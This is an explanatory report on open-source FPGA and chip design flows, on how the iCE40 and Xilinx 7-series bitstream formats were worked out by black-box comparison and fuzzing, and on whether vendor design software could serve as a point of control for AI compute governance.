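# Open-source chip design tools, documented FPGA bitstream formats, and vendor software as a point of control

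## What does chip design software do, and how could it become a point of control?

A computer chip is an electronic circuit on a small piece of silicon. A modern chip can hold billions of components, too many for engineers to draw one by one, so they describe in text what the circuit should do, and a chain of programs turns that text into a physical design. These programs are called electronic design automation, or EDA. Most are vendor software, which a chip maker or a commercial design-software company sells or supplies, usually without the source code. Academics, hobbyists and small firms have built open-source replacements. A chain of open tools that covers every step from the written description to the end product is called an open flow.

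That end product can take two forms. A factory can make a chip with a fixed circuit from a drawing, or the designer can buy a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made without a particular circuit. The owner of an FPGA sets its circuit by loading a configuration file, called a bitstream, and can change the circuit later by loading a different one. This differs from ordinary programming because a processor works through instructions one after another, whereas a configured FPGA, as *Geometry- and Topology-Informed Quantum Computing* (2026) explains, physically contains the circuit.

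### From text to bitstream or layout

Take a circuit with two inputs, a and b, and one output, y. The output should be on if both inputs were on at the last tick of a clock. In Verilog, a common language for describing hardware, the line that does the work is:

`always @(posedge clk) y <= a & b;`

In words: each time the clock signal rises, store "a AND b" in y.

The first program in the chain performs synthesis, which translates the description into a network of logic elements. Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, begins with elements that belong to no particular chip, here an AND gate and a one-bit store, and then replaces them with elements that the target chip has. *Yosys+nextpnr* (Shah, Hung and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual order for an FPGA: Yosys picks out larger structures such as memories and arithmetic, breaks what remains into gates, fits the gates into lookup tables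 (small memories that stand in for logic gates), and finally applies rules specific to the chip family. The output is a netlist, a list of elements and the connections between them. In the example, the netlist has two elements, a lookup table that computes the AND and a flip-flop that stores the result. It records that the lookup table feeds the flip-flop, but not where either sits on the chip.

The paths for FPGAs and manufactured chips split during synthesis. Yosys can target both, so the same Verilog can be used for either until the program has to choose real circuit elements. For a manufactured chip, those elements are standard cells, which are small ready-drawn circuits such as an AND gate. The factory describes them, along with its manufacturing rules, in a process design kit (PDK).

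Both branches continue with place and route, which means choosing a position for each element and a path for each connection. On an FPGA, every position and wire already exists, and the software only picks among them. When the open-source program nextpnr targets Lattice's small iCE40 chips, it first packs a lookup table and the flip-flop it feeds into one cell, then chooses a free cell on the chip, then finds wires to reach it. A last step turns these choices into a bitstream. On a manufactured chip, the area starts empty, and the software places the standard cells and draws new metal wires between them. The result is a layout, a geometric drawing usually stored as a GDSII file. The factory uses that drawing to make its masks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon.

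A layout must pass a final set of checks, called sign-off, before the factory accepts it. Handing it over to the factory is called tapeout. A designer needs a factory to agree to make the chip, whereas anyone with an FPGA board can load a bitstream within seconds and try again if it fails.

### What an FPGA contains

The basic logic element is the lookup table, or LUT. A table with *n* inputs can reproduce any logical function of those inputs because it stores the function's value for each combination of them, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. Next to the table is a flip-flop, which holds one bit from one clock tick to the next. Without flip-flops, a circuit could respond only to its present inputs, so it could not count.

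Lattice arranges these parts in logic tiles, which repeat many times across each iCE40 chip. According to Project IceStorm's *LOGIC Tile Documentation*, written by the volunteers who worked out the iCE40 bitstream format, each tile holds eight cells. Each cell has a four-input lookup table, a flip-flop and a carry unit, which is extra circuitry that speeds up addition.

A bitstream mostly controls wiring, though. Wires of fixed lengths run between the cells, and wherever two of them can meet, a routing switch can connect them. The tools call this switch a PIP (programmable interconnect point). Shah and colleagues give 85,000 logic elements for the largest chip in Lattice's ECP5 family, against 4 million wires and 28 million routing switches, or roughly 330 switches per logic element. The proportions are similar in an older Xilinx chip, the Spartan-3E XC3S1200E. In *An Open Implementation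 Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6*, Maló (2026) counts 8,672 slices in it (a slice is a pair of lookup tables with their flip-flops) and almost 7 million switches.

Makers also build in fixed blocks for jobs that lookup tables do badly. A multiplier made from lookup tables uses a great many of them, so FPGAs include ready-made multiply-and-add units, usually called DSP blocks. Blocks of memory keep data close to the logic, and *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) notes that newer parts for data centres add high-bandwidth memory. Clock circuits keep everything in step. Transceivers send and receive data at high speed, for instance over PCI Express, the link between a computer's processor and its add-in cards. A tool that can set the lookup tables but not the transceivers can still produce a working chip, but that chip cannot use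 its fastest external connections.

### One lookup table, bit by bit

A four-input lookup table stores 16 bits, one for each combination of its inputs. The inputs I3, I2, I1 and I0 form a binary number, with I3 as the leading digit. If I3 is off and the others are on, the number is 0111, or seven, and the table outputs the bit in row 7. YosysHQ's *Arbitrary logic functions*, part of the Yosys manual, writes this rule as Y = LUT[A], where the inputs A are an index into the stored value.

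If a is connected to I0 and b to I1, the two lowest inputs, the output should be 1 whenever both are 1, regardless of the values of I2 and I3. Four of the sixteen rows meet that condition.

| I3 I2 | I1 I0 = 11 | I1 I0 = 10 | I1 I0 = 01 | I1 I0 = 00 | Hexadecimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 (row 15) | 0 (row 14) | 0 (row 13) | 0 (row 12) | 8 |
| 10 | 1 (row 11) | 0 (row 10) | 0 (row 9) | 0 (row 8) | 8 |
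| 01 | 1 (row 7) | 0 (row 6) | 0 (row 5) | 0 (row 4) | 8 |
| 00 | 1 (row 3) | 0 (row 2) | 0 (row 1) | 0 (row 0) | 8 |

Reading from row 15 down to row 0 gives 1000 1000 1000 1000. Engineers shorten such strings with hexadecimal digits, each of which stands for four bits. The digit for 1000 is 8, so the whole table is 0x8888, where "0x" marks the number as hexadecimal. Adding the place values of the rows that contain a 1 gives 2³ + 2⁷ + 2¹¹ + 2¹⁵ = 34,952, which is 0x8888 in decimal. By the numbering in AMD's *LUT2* (2026), AND on two inputs is 1000, or 8, and adding two inputs that make no difference repeats this pattern four times, which also gives 0x8888.

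To get "a OR b" instead, the designer changes the stored value to 0xEEEE. The value for "one or the other but not both" is 0x6666. The silicon stays the same. There are 65,536 possible values, one for each function of four inputs.

The last step is to find where those 16 bits go in the file. AMD's *Primitive*, the public reference page for its four-input table, numbers the rows but doesn't give their positions in the bitstream. Project IceStorm has published those positions for the iCE40. In the first cell of a tile, rows 3, 7, 11 and 15 of the truth table correspond to the bits at positions 41, 43, 38 and 36 in the first line of the tile's configuration. Setting those four bits to 1 makes the cell compute AND. Also setting the bit at position 45 switches on the flip-flop, so the cell does what the line of Verilog specifies.

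The bitstream must also route the inputs to the table. Suppose signal a is travelling along one of the horizontal wires that cross the tile. One group of five bits, set to 01111, connects that wire to a short local wire, and a second group, set to 00001, connects the local wire to the table's lowest input. In each group, one bit turns the connection on and the other four select one of 16 possible sources. A bitstream consists of thousands or millions of settings like these, with no instructions and no names such as AND.

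A bit database is a published table that links each bit in a bitstream to the feature it controls. Maló's database for the Spartan-3E covers lookup table memory bits, slice settings, pin direction and electrical standard, and routing switches. Anyone with such a table can write a program that produces bitstreams, or one that converts them back into a circuit.

Reading back is harder than the example suggests, because one function can have many encodings. On the iCE40 an unconnected input reads as 0, so a table that uses only I0 and I1 only ever uses rows 0 to 3, and 0x0008 would work as well as 0x8888. Tools also differ in which inputs they use. The mapping file *cells_map.v* in Debian's Yosys package connects a one-input function to I3, the highest input. An AND of the two highest inputs would be 0xF000. No fixed pattern shows what a circuit is for, so anyone who wanted to know would have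 to reconstruct the circuit from the settings.

### Who supplies the software

Each FPGA maker supplies the tools for its own chips. AMD, which bought Xilinx, has Vivado; Altera has Quartus; Lattice has Radiant and Diamond, among others; and the Chinese maker Gowin has Gowin EDA. None of these tools produces bitstreams for a competitor's chips. In 2019, Shah and colleagues called the vendor's closed tools the "sole entry point" to the silicon, and they wrote their own framework as a first step away from relying on vendor tools.

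Users can still depend on a vendor's software after the vendor has lost interest in the product. Teaching laboratories still use boards with the Spartan-3E, a chip that Xilinx's Vivado software does not support. Until Maló's open flow, the only program that supported it was Vivado's predecessor, ISE 14.7, which Xilinx discontinued and has not updated since 2013. Such software is also expensive to replace, even for its owner. Xilinx spent about $200 million and 1,000 person-years on Vivado.

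For manufactured chips, the suppliers are independent software companies. Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) at more than 75 percent of worldwide revenue, and says only these three cover the entire design process for all types of chip. Smaller firms survive by doing one or a few of the 40-odd steps well, and chip designers routinely mix tools from several suppliers. Kleinhans expects the concentration to last at the leading edge because a typical supplier spends more than 35 percent of its revenue on research, engineers dislike relearning their tools, and manufacturers would rather prepare each new process for three partners than for thirty. Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also find that American companies dominate design tools, though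 their share is slowly declining.

### When is a step a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a step that no user can skip or replace with a substitute, and whose operator can see what passes through it or refuse it.

The idea of a point of control comes from geography. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* lists straits such as Hormuz alongside pipelines and chip factories as concentrated points through which a wider system has to move. Vendor software for an FPGA fits this description as long as the bitstream format is secret, because the chip is useless without a bitstream and only the vendor's program can write one.

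A point of control needs someone to operate it, and software may have nobody monitoring its use. A vendor can decline to issue or renew a licence, and if its tools run on its own servers, it can also inspect the designs that customers send. Once a customer has a licensed copy on an offline computer, the vendor can see almost nothing and has little left to refuse.

Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official interviewed in *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025), argues that market share alone proves little, because it also matters how quickly customers could find a substitute. A country might make 90 percent of the world's clothing, but if it stopped selling T-shirts, its customers could start their own T-shirt industry within months. China refines about the same share of the world's rare earths, and replacing that capacity would take many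 years. Kleinhans's definition for the chip industry also includes high barriers to entering the market.

An open tool can give users a way around a vendor's software without being a good substitute for it. Once a bit database exists, a determined user can get a working chip without using the vendor's software. But a company with a product to ship will stay with the vendor's software if the open tool produces slow circuits or cannot configure the transceivers. Shah and colleagues did not expect their framework to compete with commercial tools, which they thought would remain in use for production. They recommended it for experiments and unusual designs.

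People who want to limit AI computing look for points of control in hardware because it is easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: large computing clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, inspectors can count chips and measure their performance, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. Existing controls rely heavily on the last of these, and export restrictions on AI chips depend on manufacturing staying concentrated, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Smugglers also evade the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. These weaknesses have led to interest in other points of control, including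 the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to verify the location of AI chips, was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Design software is another candidate, since every chip begins as a design and a vendor could, for example, refuse to serve certain customers. This control depends on three conditions: users can't bypass the vendor's software, they have no adequate substitute, and the vendor can see or refuse what they do. Open tools affect the first two, because a documented format can let users bypass the vendor's software and a good enough open design flow can replace it. The third depends on how the vendor licenses and runs its programs.

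## How were the iCE40 and Xilinx 7-series bitstream formats worked out?

Lattice and Xilinx kept the meaning of most configuration bits secret, so outsiders had to work it out from the bitstreams that the vendors' programs produce. They treated each program as a black box, giving it a design they understood and studying the file it wrote. In the simplest version of the method, someone makes two designs that differ in one feature, such as one row of a lookup table, and runs the vendor's program on both. If only one configuration bit differs between the two files, that bit controls that feature, and it goes into the bit database.

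The two files usually differ by much more than one bit. A Xilinx bitstream starts with a header that includes the time of creation, and both companies' formats contain a checksum, a number computed from the data to catch transmission errors. Experimenters therefore have to extract the configuration data and compare only that. Place and route is a bigger problem, because a small change to a design can lead the vendor's program to choose other positions and wires, which changes bits throughout the file. Experimenters avoid this by fixing elements in position, or by changing a setting after place and route has finished.

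Testing features one at a time would also take too long on a chip with millions of routing switches. Two regularities in how FPGAs store their settings make the work manageable.

### Repeated tiles and features that combine by OR

Note and Rannaud (2008), in *From the bitstream to the netlist*, relied on two regularities when they decoded Xilinx's Virtex chips. They assumed that every logic tile uses the same layout, so a given routing switch sets the same bits in each tile. They also assumed that switches combine by OR, so a bit is 1 if at least one active switch in the tile sets it, and 0 otherwise.

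Because the tiles repeat, one bitstream contains thousands of small experiments, one in each tile. Because features combine by OR, an experimenter can take the experiments apart again. Here is an invented example with three tiles:

| Tile | Active switches | Bits set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | 3, 8, 12, 20 |
| 2 | P and R | 3, 5, 8, 17 |
| 3 | Q and S | 6, 9, 12, 20 |

Switch P is active in tiles 1 and 2, which share only bits 3 and 8, so those bits belong to P. Switch Q is active in tiles 1 and 3, which share only bits 12 and 20, so those belong to Q. Removing the bits already assigned leaves 5 and 17 for R, and 6 and 9 for S.

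Subtraction would give wrong results if two active switches in a tile shared a bit. Note and Rannaud argued that only switches leading to the same wire share bits, and a working design never turns on two of those together, because that would drive one wire with two signals. On one bitstream for a mid-sized Virtex-II chip, looking for common bits alone recovered 70 percent of the switch database in about five seconds. Adding subtraction recovered every switch the bitstream used, in about ten seconds. The assumptions were guesses about Xilinx's silicon, and the evidence for them is that the resulting software worked.

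The calculation needs a list of the active switches in each tile, and Xilinx supplied that too. Its tools could export a finished design as a text file in a format called XDL, which lists every switch in use. Note and Rannaud could compare a bitstream with the vendor's description of the same design, so they didn't have to guess what the bitstream contained. They called the task "surprisingly easy" and hoped to persuade vendors to publish their formats. Their program did not recover a full netlist, because it lacked a map of the fixed wires between tiles.

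By their account, the company NeoCad had earlier offered alternative tools for Xilinx chips, and another company, ClearLogic, had broken Altera's bitstream format. Later academic work relied on XDL. The Torc tools let researchers edit Xilinx designs through it, and *Bil* (Benz, Seffrin and Huss, 2012) used it to build a library for reading Virtex bitstreams. According to BIL's *Application data flow overview*, the library recovers only the switches that connect tiles, not the switches inside a tile or the logic settings.

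BIL also learned from a single design, so any switch that the design didn't use stayed unknown. Seo, Yoon and colleagues wanted to find malicious circuits hidden in bitstreams. In *Towards Reverse Engineering FPGA Bitstreams for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2018), they gave BIL 314 pairs of bitstreams and XDL files instead. On a Virtex-5 chip, this raised the share of interconnect switches in the database from 87 to 93.6 percent. They also found 80 cases in which two switches always appeared together, and seven in which three did. More designs of the same kind can't separate such switches. That requires a design that uses one without the other, which the vendor's program may never produce.

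### Project IceStorm

Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser chose Lattice's iCE40 because it is small and very regular, with only three main kinds of tile (logic, memory and input/output) and just under 8,000 lookup tables in the largest chip. Lattice sold a development board, the iCEstick, for about $25. In the talk *A Free and Open Source Verilog-to-Bitstream Flow for iCE40 FPGAs* (2015), Wolf recommended it to anyone afraid of breaking a board by setting configuration bits by hand, because it is cheap to replace.

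The settings of each iCE40 tile form a block 16 bits high. The block is 54 bits wide for a logic tile, 42 for a memory tile and 18 for an input/output tile, so a logic tile has 864 bits. The HX1K, one of the smaller chips, has ten columns of 16 logic tiles, with 138,240 configuration bits in total. Because these tiles share the same layout, Wolf and Lasser had to work out the meaning of only 864 bit positions to cover all of them.

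The first step was to decode the file's outer layer. Project IceStorm's *Bitstream File Format Documentation* describes an iCE40 bitstream as opening with comments, followed by the hexadecimal marker 7EAA997E and a series of commands. The first half of each one-byte command identifies it, and the second half gives the length of the number that follows. Commands load the configuration by selecting one of four memory banks, setting its width and height, and sending a block of data. Other commands set the internal oscillator's speed range, reset or check the checksum, and wake the chip when loading is complete.

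Each bank covers a quarter of the chip, and its addresses start at that quarter's outer corner, so the layout is mirrored from one quarter to the next. The input/output tiles along the top and bottom edges have their bits out of order, in what the documentation calls "a strange permutation pattern". The checksum is CRC-16-CCITT, a standard 16-bit checksum that anyone can compute. It shows whether the data arrived intact, but it isn't a signature and doesn't identify the program that made the file.

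Wolf and Lasser released their first results on 22 March 2015. On 13 April they published a rewritten version of iceunpack, which turns a bitstream into text with a block of zeros and ones for each tile, and added icepack, which turns the text back into a bitstream. Outsiders could now write bitstreams as well as read them, but they still needed a program to decide which bits to set. A programmer named Cotton Seed used Wolf's documentation to write arachne-pnr, a place-and-route program that did this. By 27 May the open flow worked, with Yosys synthesizing the design, arachne-pnr placing and routing it, and icepack producing the bitstream.

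Project IceStorm took longer to cover the remaining chips, adding support for the 8K chips in July 2015, the tiny LP384 in March 2017 and the UltraPlus chips in January 2018. It also added a timing analyser in January 2016.

Wolf checked the database independently of the experiments that produced it. A script generated random Verilog designs and ran them through Lattice's software. A program called icebox_vlog then used the database to turn each bitstream back into Verilog, and Yosys tested whether the original and recovered circuits were logically equivalent. The test compared logic rather than text because the recovered Verilog rarely looks like the original. Project IceStorm gives the example of a design that computes "a AND b", for which icebox_vlog returns the equivalent `b ? a : 0`, meaning "a if b is on, otherwise 0". Some users thought the aim of turning bitstreams back into Verilog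 was to steal their designs, and they sent Wolf hate mail.

Wolf could not create any design that set certain bits and concluded that they were probably unused, which the talk called "a pretty fair guess". Wolf and Lasser also knew the file's commands only from how Lattice's program used them, and the documentation warns that nobody knows what the chip would do if a file used them differently. Black-box work describes the part of the format that the vendor's program uses, and the chip may accept more.

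### Project X-Ray

Xilinx's 7-series chips are much larger and more varied than the iCE40. The bitstream for one of the smaller ones, the XC7A50T, contains 547,420 configuration words of 32 bits, or about 17.5 million bits. Xilinx's official flows let users customise several steps, but every flow ends in Vivado, according to *Bitfiltrator*, a paper on a general method for decoding Xilinx formats. Project X-Ray, part of the open-source FPGA project F4PGA (formerly SymbiFlow), set out to document the chips well enough for an open flow to write the bitstream instead.

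Xilinx had already published much of the outer layer in its configuration guides. After a marker, the bitstream writes values to registers in the chip. One register takes a code for the chip model, another takes an address, and a third takes the data. The data come in frames of 101 words. For a column of logic, a frame holds two words for each of 50 tiles and one word for the clock circuitry. The bitstream also contains a checksum, but F4PGA's *Project X-Ray Documentation* (2025) reports that a bitstream with all its checksum commands removed still loads. The unknown part was the meaning of the bits inside the frames.

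To find it, contributors wrote fuzzers, which are sets of scripts that each cover one kind of feature. A fuzzer generates many variations of a design, called specimens, runs them through Vivado and looks for bits that change along with the feature.

The fuzzer that locates the tiles comes closest to the two-design comparison. It puts one lookup table at a fixed position in each column of the chip and makes a reference bitstream. Then it makes more bitstreams, each with one bit of one lookup table changed. The address of the changed bit gives the starting address of that column, and a script calculates the positions of the other tiles from it.

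Changing one thing per bitstream is slow, so most fuzzers change many things at once. Suppose 200 tiles each have one setting that can be on or off. Eight designs are enough to give every setting a different on-off pattern, because eight designs allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns. If tile 57's setting is on, off, off, on, on, off, on, off across the eight designs, the bit that follows the same pattern controls it.

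Eight designs is the minimum, and it is enough only if no two settings follow the same pattern across them. If each design's settings are chosen at random, about 78 of the 19,900 possible pairs are expected to still share a pattern after eight designs. After 20 designs, the expected number falls to about 0.02, so 12 more designs remove nearly all the ambiguity.

### One fuzzer, from design to database entry

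A pin with nothing connected to it can drift between 0 and 1. The chip can prevent this by tying the pin weakly to the supply voltage (a pull-up) or to ground (a pull-down), or by holding its last value (a keeper). Following the recipe in F4PGA's guide for contributors, a fuzzer would find the bits for this setting in five steps:

1. A Python script, `top.py`, writes a Verilog design that uses many pins and gives each one a random pull setting. It saves its choices in a table.
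2. A second script, `generate.tcl`, runs inside Vivado and has it place and route the design and write a bitstream. The design does nothing useful, so the scripts must also tell Vivado not to optimise parts of it away.
3. The fuzzer repeats this with new random choices until it has enough specimens.
4. A third script, `generate.py`, cuts each bitstream into segments that correspond to tiles. Using the saved table, it labels each segment with the features that are on and off.
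5. A program called segmatch compares the labels with the bits across all the segments and works out which bits follow which feature.

For the first pin in one type of input/output tile, the published database gives these values:

| Setting | Bit 38_92 | Bit 38_94 | Bit 39_93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull-up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull-down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeper | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number before the underscore counts frames from the tile's first frame, and the number after it counts bits within the tile's part of that frame. The database entry for the pull-up is a single line:

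`LIOB33.IOB_Y0.PULLTYPE.PULLUP !38_92 38_94 39_93`

An exclamation mark means that the bit must be 0. The database needs this mark because the four settings are mutually exclusive and are encoded in the same three bits. A program that searched only for bits set to 1 would find nothing for the pull-down, whose code is three zeros. The OR rule still holds between independent features, such as the settings of two different pins.

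Routing switches use codes as well. Each wire that a switch can drive has a block of around ten bits, and turning on one of its switches sets two of those bits. For a wire named SE2BEG3, bits 05_57 and 11_56 select one source, and bits 08_56 and 11_56 select another. Setting all three bits is invalid. Note and Rannaud had found the same two-bit arrangement in the Virtex-II.

### What the database contains

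The results go into plain text files, and a program that writes bitstreams needs several of them together.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `tilegrid` | Every tile on the chip, with the address where its bits begin |
| `segbits` | The bits for each feature of a type of tile |
| `mask` | All the bits that can affect a type of tile |
| `ppips` | Connections that have no bits of their own |
| `tileconn` | Which wires in neighbouring tiles join up |
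| `package_pins` | Which tile each pin of the chip belongs to |

The `ppips` file exists because Vivado lists some connections as switches even though no bits in the bitstream control them. Some are permanently on, and others describe what a wire does when nothing else drives it. Without this file, a program would look for the missing bits and report an error.

The `tilegrid` file records where each tile's configuration bits start, and the `segbits` files record what each bit does and its offset from that start. One `segbits` entry therefore applies to every tile of the same type on every chip in the family. For example, one type of logic tile has a configuration bit at 01_02, meaning one frame after the tile's first frame, at bit 2 of the tile's starting word. If `tilegrid` lists a tile of this type as starting at frame 0x00400100, word 0, the bit is in frame 0x00400101, at bit 2 of word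 0. For another that starts at frame 0x00020800, word 99, the bit is in frame 0x00020801, at bit 2 of word 99.

This makes adding a related chip much less work than starting a new family. When contributors added the XC7A100T, they already knew its tiles and only had to work out how they were arranged, so they reran seven existing fuzzers and wrote no new ones.

An open flow also needs data on signal delays, because a circuit fails if a signal arrives after the clock tick that should store it. The database gives switch delays at the fast and slow extremes of manufacturing, along with electrical resistance and capacitance. For one switch in a memory tile, the delays range from 0.038 to 0.134 nanoseconds. To check the model, contributors compile designs in Vivado, extract the route and estimated delay of each connection, and compare Vivado's estimates with their own. Most connections agree to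 within 1.5 percent. Clock wiring is an exception, and Vivado seems to use a lookup table for it that the contributors don't understand. Nobody measured a chip for this comparison, so it doesn't show how accurately X-Ray predicts delays in real hardware.

### What stayed unsolved

Random designs don't always contain the examples a fuzzer needs. In one successful run recorded in F4PGA's documentation, the main routing fuzzer used 200 designs and left 279 switches to a follow-up fuzzer, which cut the list to nine. Another run went through twelve rounds of 48 designs and failed with 495 switches still unsolved. The documentation's advice is to restart the follow-up fuzzer when it fails. Wrong answers are a bigger risk than missing ones. The general fuzzers occasionally solved one group of switches incorrectly, so contributors wrote a separate fuzzer for that group.

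Other gaps remain in the June 2025 documentation. The fuzzer for one part of the clock network cannot solve a family of its switches. The database does not cover the feature that matches the faster pins' electrical impedance to the circuit board. Vivado's bitstreams also write a zero to a register that is documented only as "No idea what this does yet". An open flow can copy that zero without anyone knowing its purpose, and it can avoid the unsolved switches, although this leaves fewer routing choices. But it has no such workaround when a design needs a feature whose bits are missing.

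### The vendor's program as a source of examples

People need Vivado only to rebuild or extend the database, because the specimens have to come from it. A script downloads a current copy of the finished database, and Project X-Ray releases its work under the ISC licence, which permits almost any use.

The fuzzers work only with Vivado 2017.2, according to F4PGA's installation guide. Later versions behave slightly differently. For instance, versions from 2017.3 onward reject one combination of a lookup table and a selector that 2017.2 accepts. The project never accepts direct corrections to the database. Contributors change the fuzzers instead, and the maintainers rebuild the database from scratch, so even a small correction requires running Vivado.

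Xilinx's successor, AMD, could therefore make a new chip family harder to document by restricting the software for it. It could not withdraw the 7-series database, which anyone can copy, and it has little control over copies of Vivado 2017.2 already installed offline. With the black-box method, one person with a working copy of the vendor's program can produce the sample bitstreams, and everyone else can use the result. A vendor that wanted to keep a new format secret by restricting software would have to withhold the program from every customer who might publish, including customers it has no other reason to refuse.

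## How do Yosys and nextpnr turn a circuit description into a bitstream?

A bit database records what each configuration bit does, but a program still has to work out which bits a given circuit needs. In the open flow, Yosys and nextpnr do most of that work. A two-bit counter, adapted from an example in the Yosys manual, is small enough to follow through every stage:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (en) count <= count + 1;
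assign last = en & count[1] & count[0];
```

At each clock tick, the counter advances by one if the input `en` (enable) is on, going from 0 to 3 and then back to 0. The low bit of the count is `count[0]` and the high bit is `count[1]`. The output `last` is on when the next tick will take the counter from 3 back to 0.

Four commands turn this file into a running circuit on Lattice's iCEstick board. They follow the example in nextpnr's installation instructions, with the counter's file names filled in:

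```
yosys -p 'synth_ice40 -top counter -json counter.json' counter.v
nextpnr-ice40 --hx1k --json counter.json --pcf counter.pcf --asc counter.asc
icepack counter.asc counter.bin
iceprog counter.bin
```

Yosys writes a netlist. The iCE40 version of nextpnr places and routes it on an HX1K chip, using a `.pcf` file in which the designer lists the pin for each signal. Then icepack produces the bitstream, and iceprog loads it onto the board.

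### Synthesis as a chain of passes

Claire Wolf began Yosys as a bachelor's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, before the work on the iCE40 format. Yosys consists of many small commands called passes. Each pass reads the circuit, makes one kind of change and leaves the result in the same internal format, RTLIL (register-transfer-level intermediate language). According to the current manual (YosysHQ, 2026), the main benefit of a single format is that developers can reorder, remove or insert passes. The command `synth_ice40` runs a ready-made sequence of passes for Lattice's iCE40 chips, and the sequences for other FPGAs reuse most of the same passes.

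A circuit in RTLIL contains cells, wires, memories and processes. Cells are operations such as addition, and wires connect them. A process holds the parts of the Verilog that describe behaviour, such as the `if` in the counter. Synthesis replaces every process and memory with cells and wires, then replaces every cell with something the chip contains.

A single RTLIL wire can carry many bits, so in the early passes `count` is one two-bit wire and the plus sign is one adder. This makes it easy for a pass to find a whole adder or multiplier and assign it to dedicated hardware. Finding one is much harder after Yosys has broken it into gates.

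The counter changes as follows:

| After | The counter consists of |
|---|---|
| Reading the Verilog | an adder, two AND cells and a process |
| `proc` | an adder, two AND cells, a multiplexer and a two-bit register |
| `opt` | an adder, two AND cells and a two-bit register with an enable input |
| `techmap` | a NOT gate, an XOR gate, two AND gates and two flip-flops |
| ABC | three lookup tables and two flip-flops |

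The `proc` pass turns the `if` into a multiplexer, a cell that selects one of two inputs. This one selects the new count if `en` is on and the old count if `en` is off. Reloading the old count has the same effect as not loading anything, so `opt` replaces the multiplexer with an enable input on the register.

Another pass, `wreduce`, removes unneeded bits. Verilog treats a plain 1 as a 32-bit number, so the adder starts with a 32-bit result, but the counter uses only two of those bits. The `techmap` pass then replaces each remaining cell with simpler ones. Adding 1 always flips the low bit, which takes a NOT gate. It flips the high bit only if the low bit is 1, which takes an XOR gate (its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1).

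### Memories and arithmetic

Unlike the counter, the design that YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter* follows has memory. It is a queue that holds up to 256 values of 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits. The Verilog declares an array without mentioning the iCE40's memory blocks, so Yosys has to infer from how the design reads and writes the array that a memory block can implement it.

Yosys first gathers all the reads and writes of the array into one memory cell. The `memory_libmap` pass then compares the ways of building that cell on the chip. For this queue, it scores a memory block at 78 and flip-flops at 2,048, and picks the block because its score is lower. The queue would not fit in flip-flops, because the HX1K has only 1,280 of them in its logic tiles.

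If the queue reads and writes the same address on one clock tick, the Verilog requires the read to return the old value, but the iCE40 memory block's output is undefined. Yosys adds logic around the block to produce the right value. The finished queue uses one memory block, 58 lookup tables, 51 flip-flops and 26 carry units.

The carry units come from the queue's counters. Yosys converts additions and subtractions into a common arithmetic cell, then maps that cell onto the carry hardware next to the lookup tables. An 8-bit address counter in the queue keeps six carry units, because the lowest bit has no carry in and nothing uses the highest bit's carry out. The 2-bit counter needs none for the same reasons. On the iCE40, Yosys uses the chip's DSP blocks for multiplication only if the designer adds the option `-dsp`.

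### Fitting gates into lookup tables

Yosys passes the remaining gates to ABC, a logic synthesis program from the University of California, Berkeley, which replaces them with lookup tables. A four-input table can replace any group of gates that has one output and depends on at most four signals, however many gates are in the group.

ABC has to choose which gates to group into each table. For example, the output `last` comes from two AND gates in a row. One table can replace both gates, because together they depend on only three signals, `en`, `count[1]` and `count[0]`. ABC could also give each gate its own table, but a signal would then pass through two tables. Large networks allow a vast number of such groupings. ABC looks for the mapping with the lowest delay, and then reduces the number of tables as far as it can without adding delay.

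The simpler of two modes counts every lookup table as one unit of delay and ignores everything else on the chip. The slowest path by this measure may not be the slowest on the chip, because a path through a multiplier can take longer than one through several tables. The newer mode, ABC9, uses delays in picoseconds, with a separate delay for each input of a table, and includes adders and multipliers as boxes with known delays. It can also connect the most timing-critical signal to a table's fastest input. The iCE40 flow uses ABC9.

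The counter ends up with three tables. If each uses its highest-numbered inputs, the NOT table contains 0x00FF, the XOR table contains 0x0FF0, and the table for `last` contains 0xC000. The netlist also lists the two flip-flops and all the connections.

To support a new chip family, developers write new substitution rules in Verilog and leave the passes unchanged. Shah and colleagues give the rule for an eight-input function on a Xilinx 7-series chip, whose tables have six inputs. The rule splits the function into two seven-input tables and a multiplexer. Another rule then splits each seven-input table in the same way, which produces four six-input tables and three multiplexers in total.

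### Packing and placement

On the iCE40, nextpnr starts by packing each lookup table with the flip-flop it feeds. The NOT table and its flip-flop become cell A, which holds `count[0]`. The XOR table and its flip-flop become cell B, which holds `count[1]`. The table for `last` feeds no flip-flop, so it takes up cell C alone.

Placement then gives each cell a position. A good placement puts connected cells close together, since long wires are slow and use up routing. Measuring the true length would require routing the design, so placers use an estimate, the half-perimeter wire length (HPWL). For one net, meaning one signal and everything it connects to, the formula is:

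HPWL = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

Here x_max and x_min are the highest and lowest column numbers among the net's cells, and y_max and y_min are the highest and lowest row numbers. The result is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around those cells. The placer tries to minimise the sum of these values over all nets.

Suppose A is at column 2, row 3, B at column 5, row 3, and C at column 4, row 7. The net `count[0]` connects all three cells, so its length is (5 − 2) + (7 − 3) = 7. The net `count[1]` connects B and C, so its length is (5 − 4) + (7 − 3) = 5. Moving C to row 4 cuts the lengths to 4 and 2, and their total from 12 to 6.

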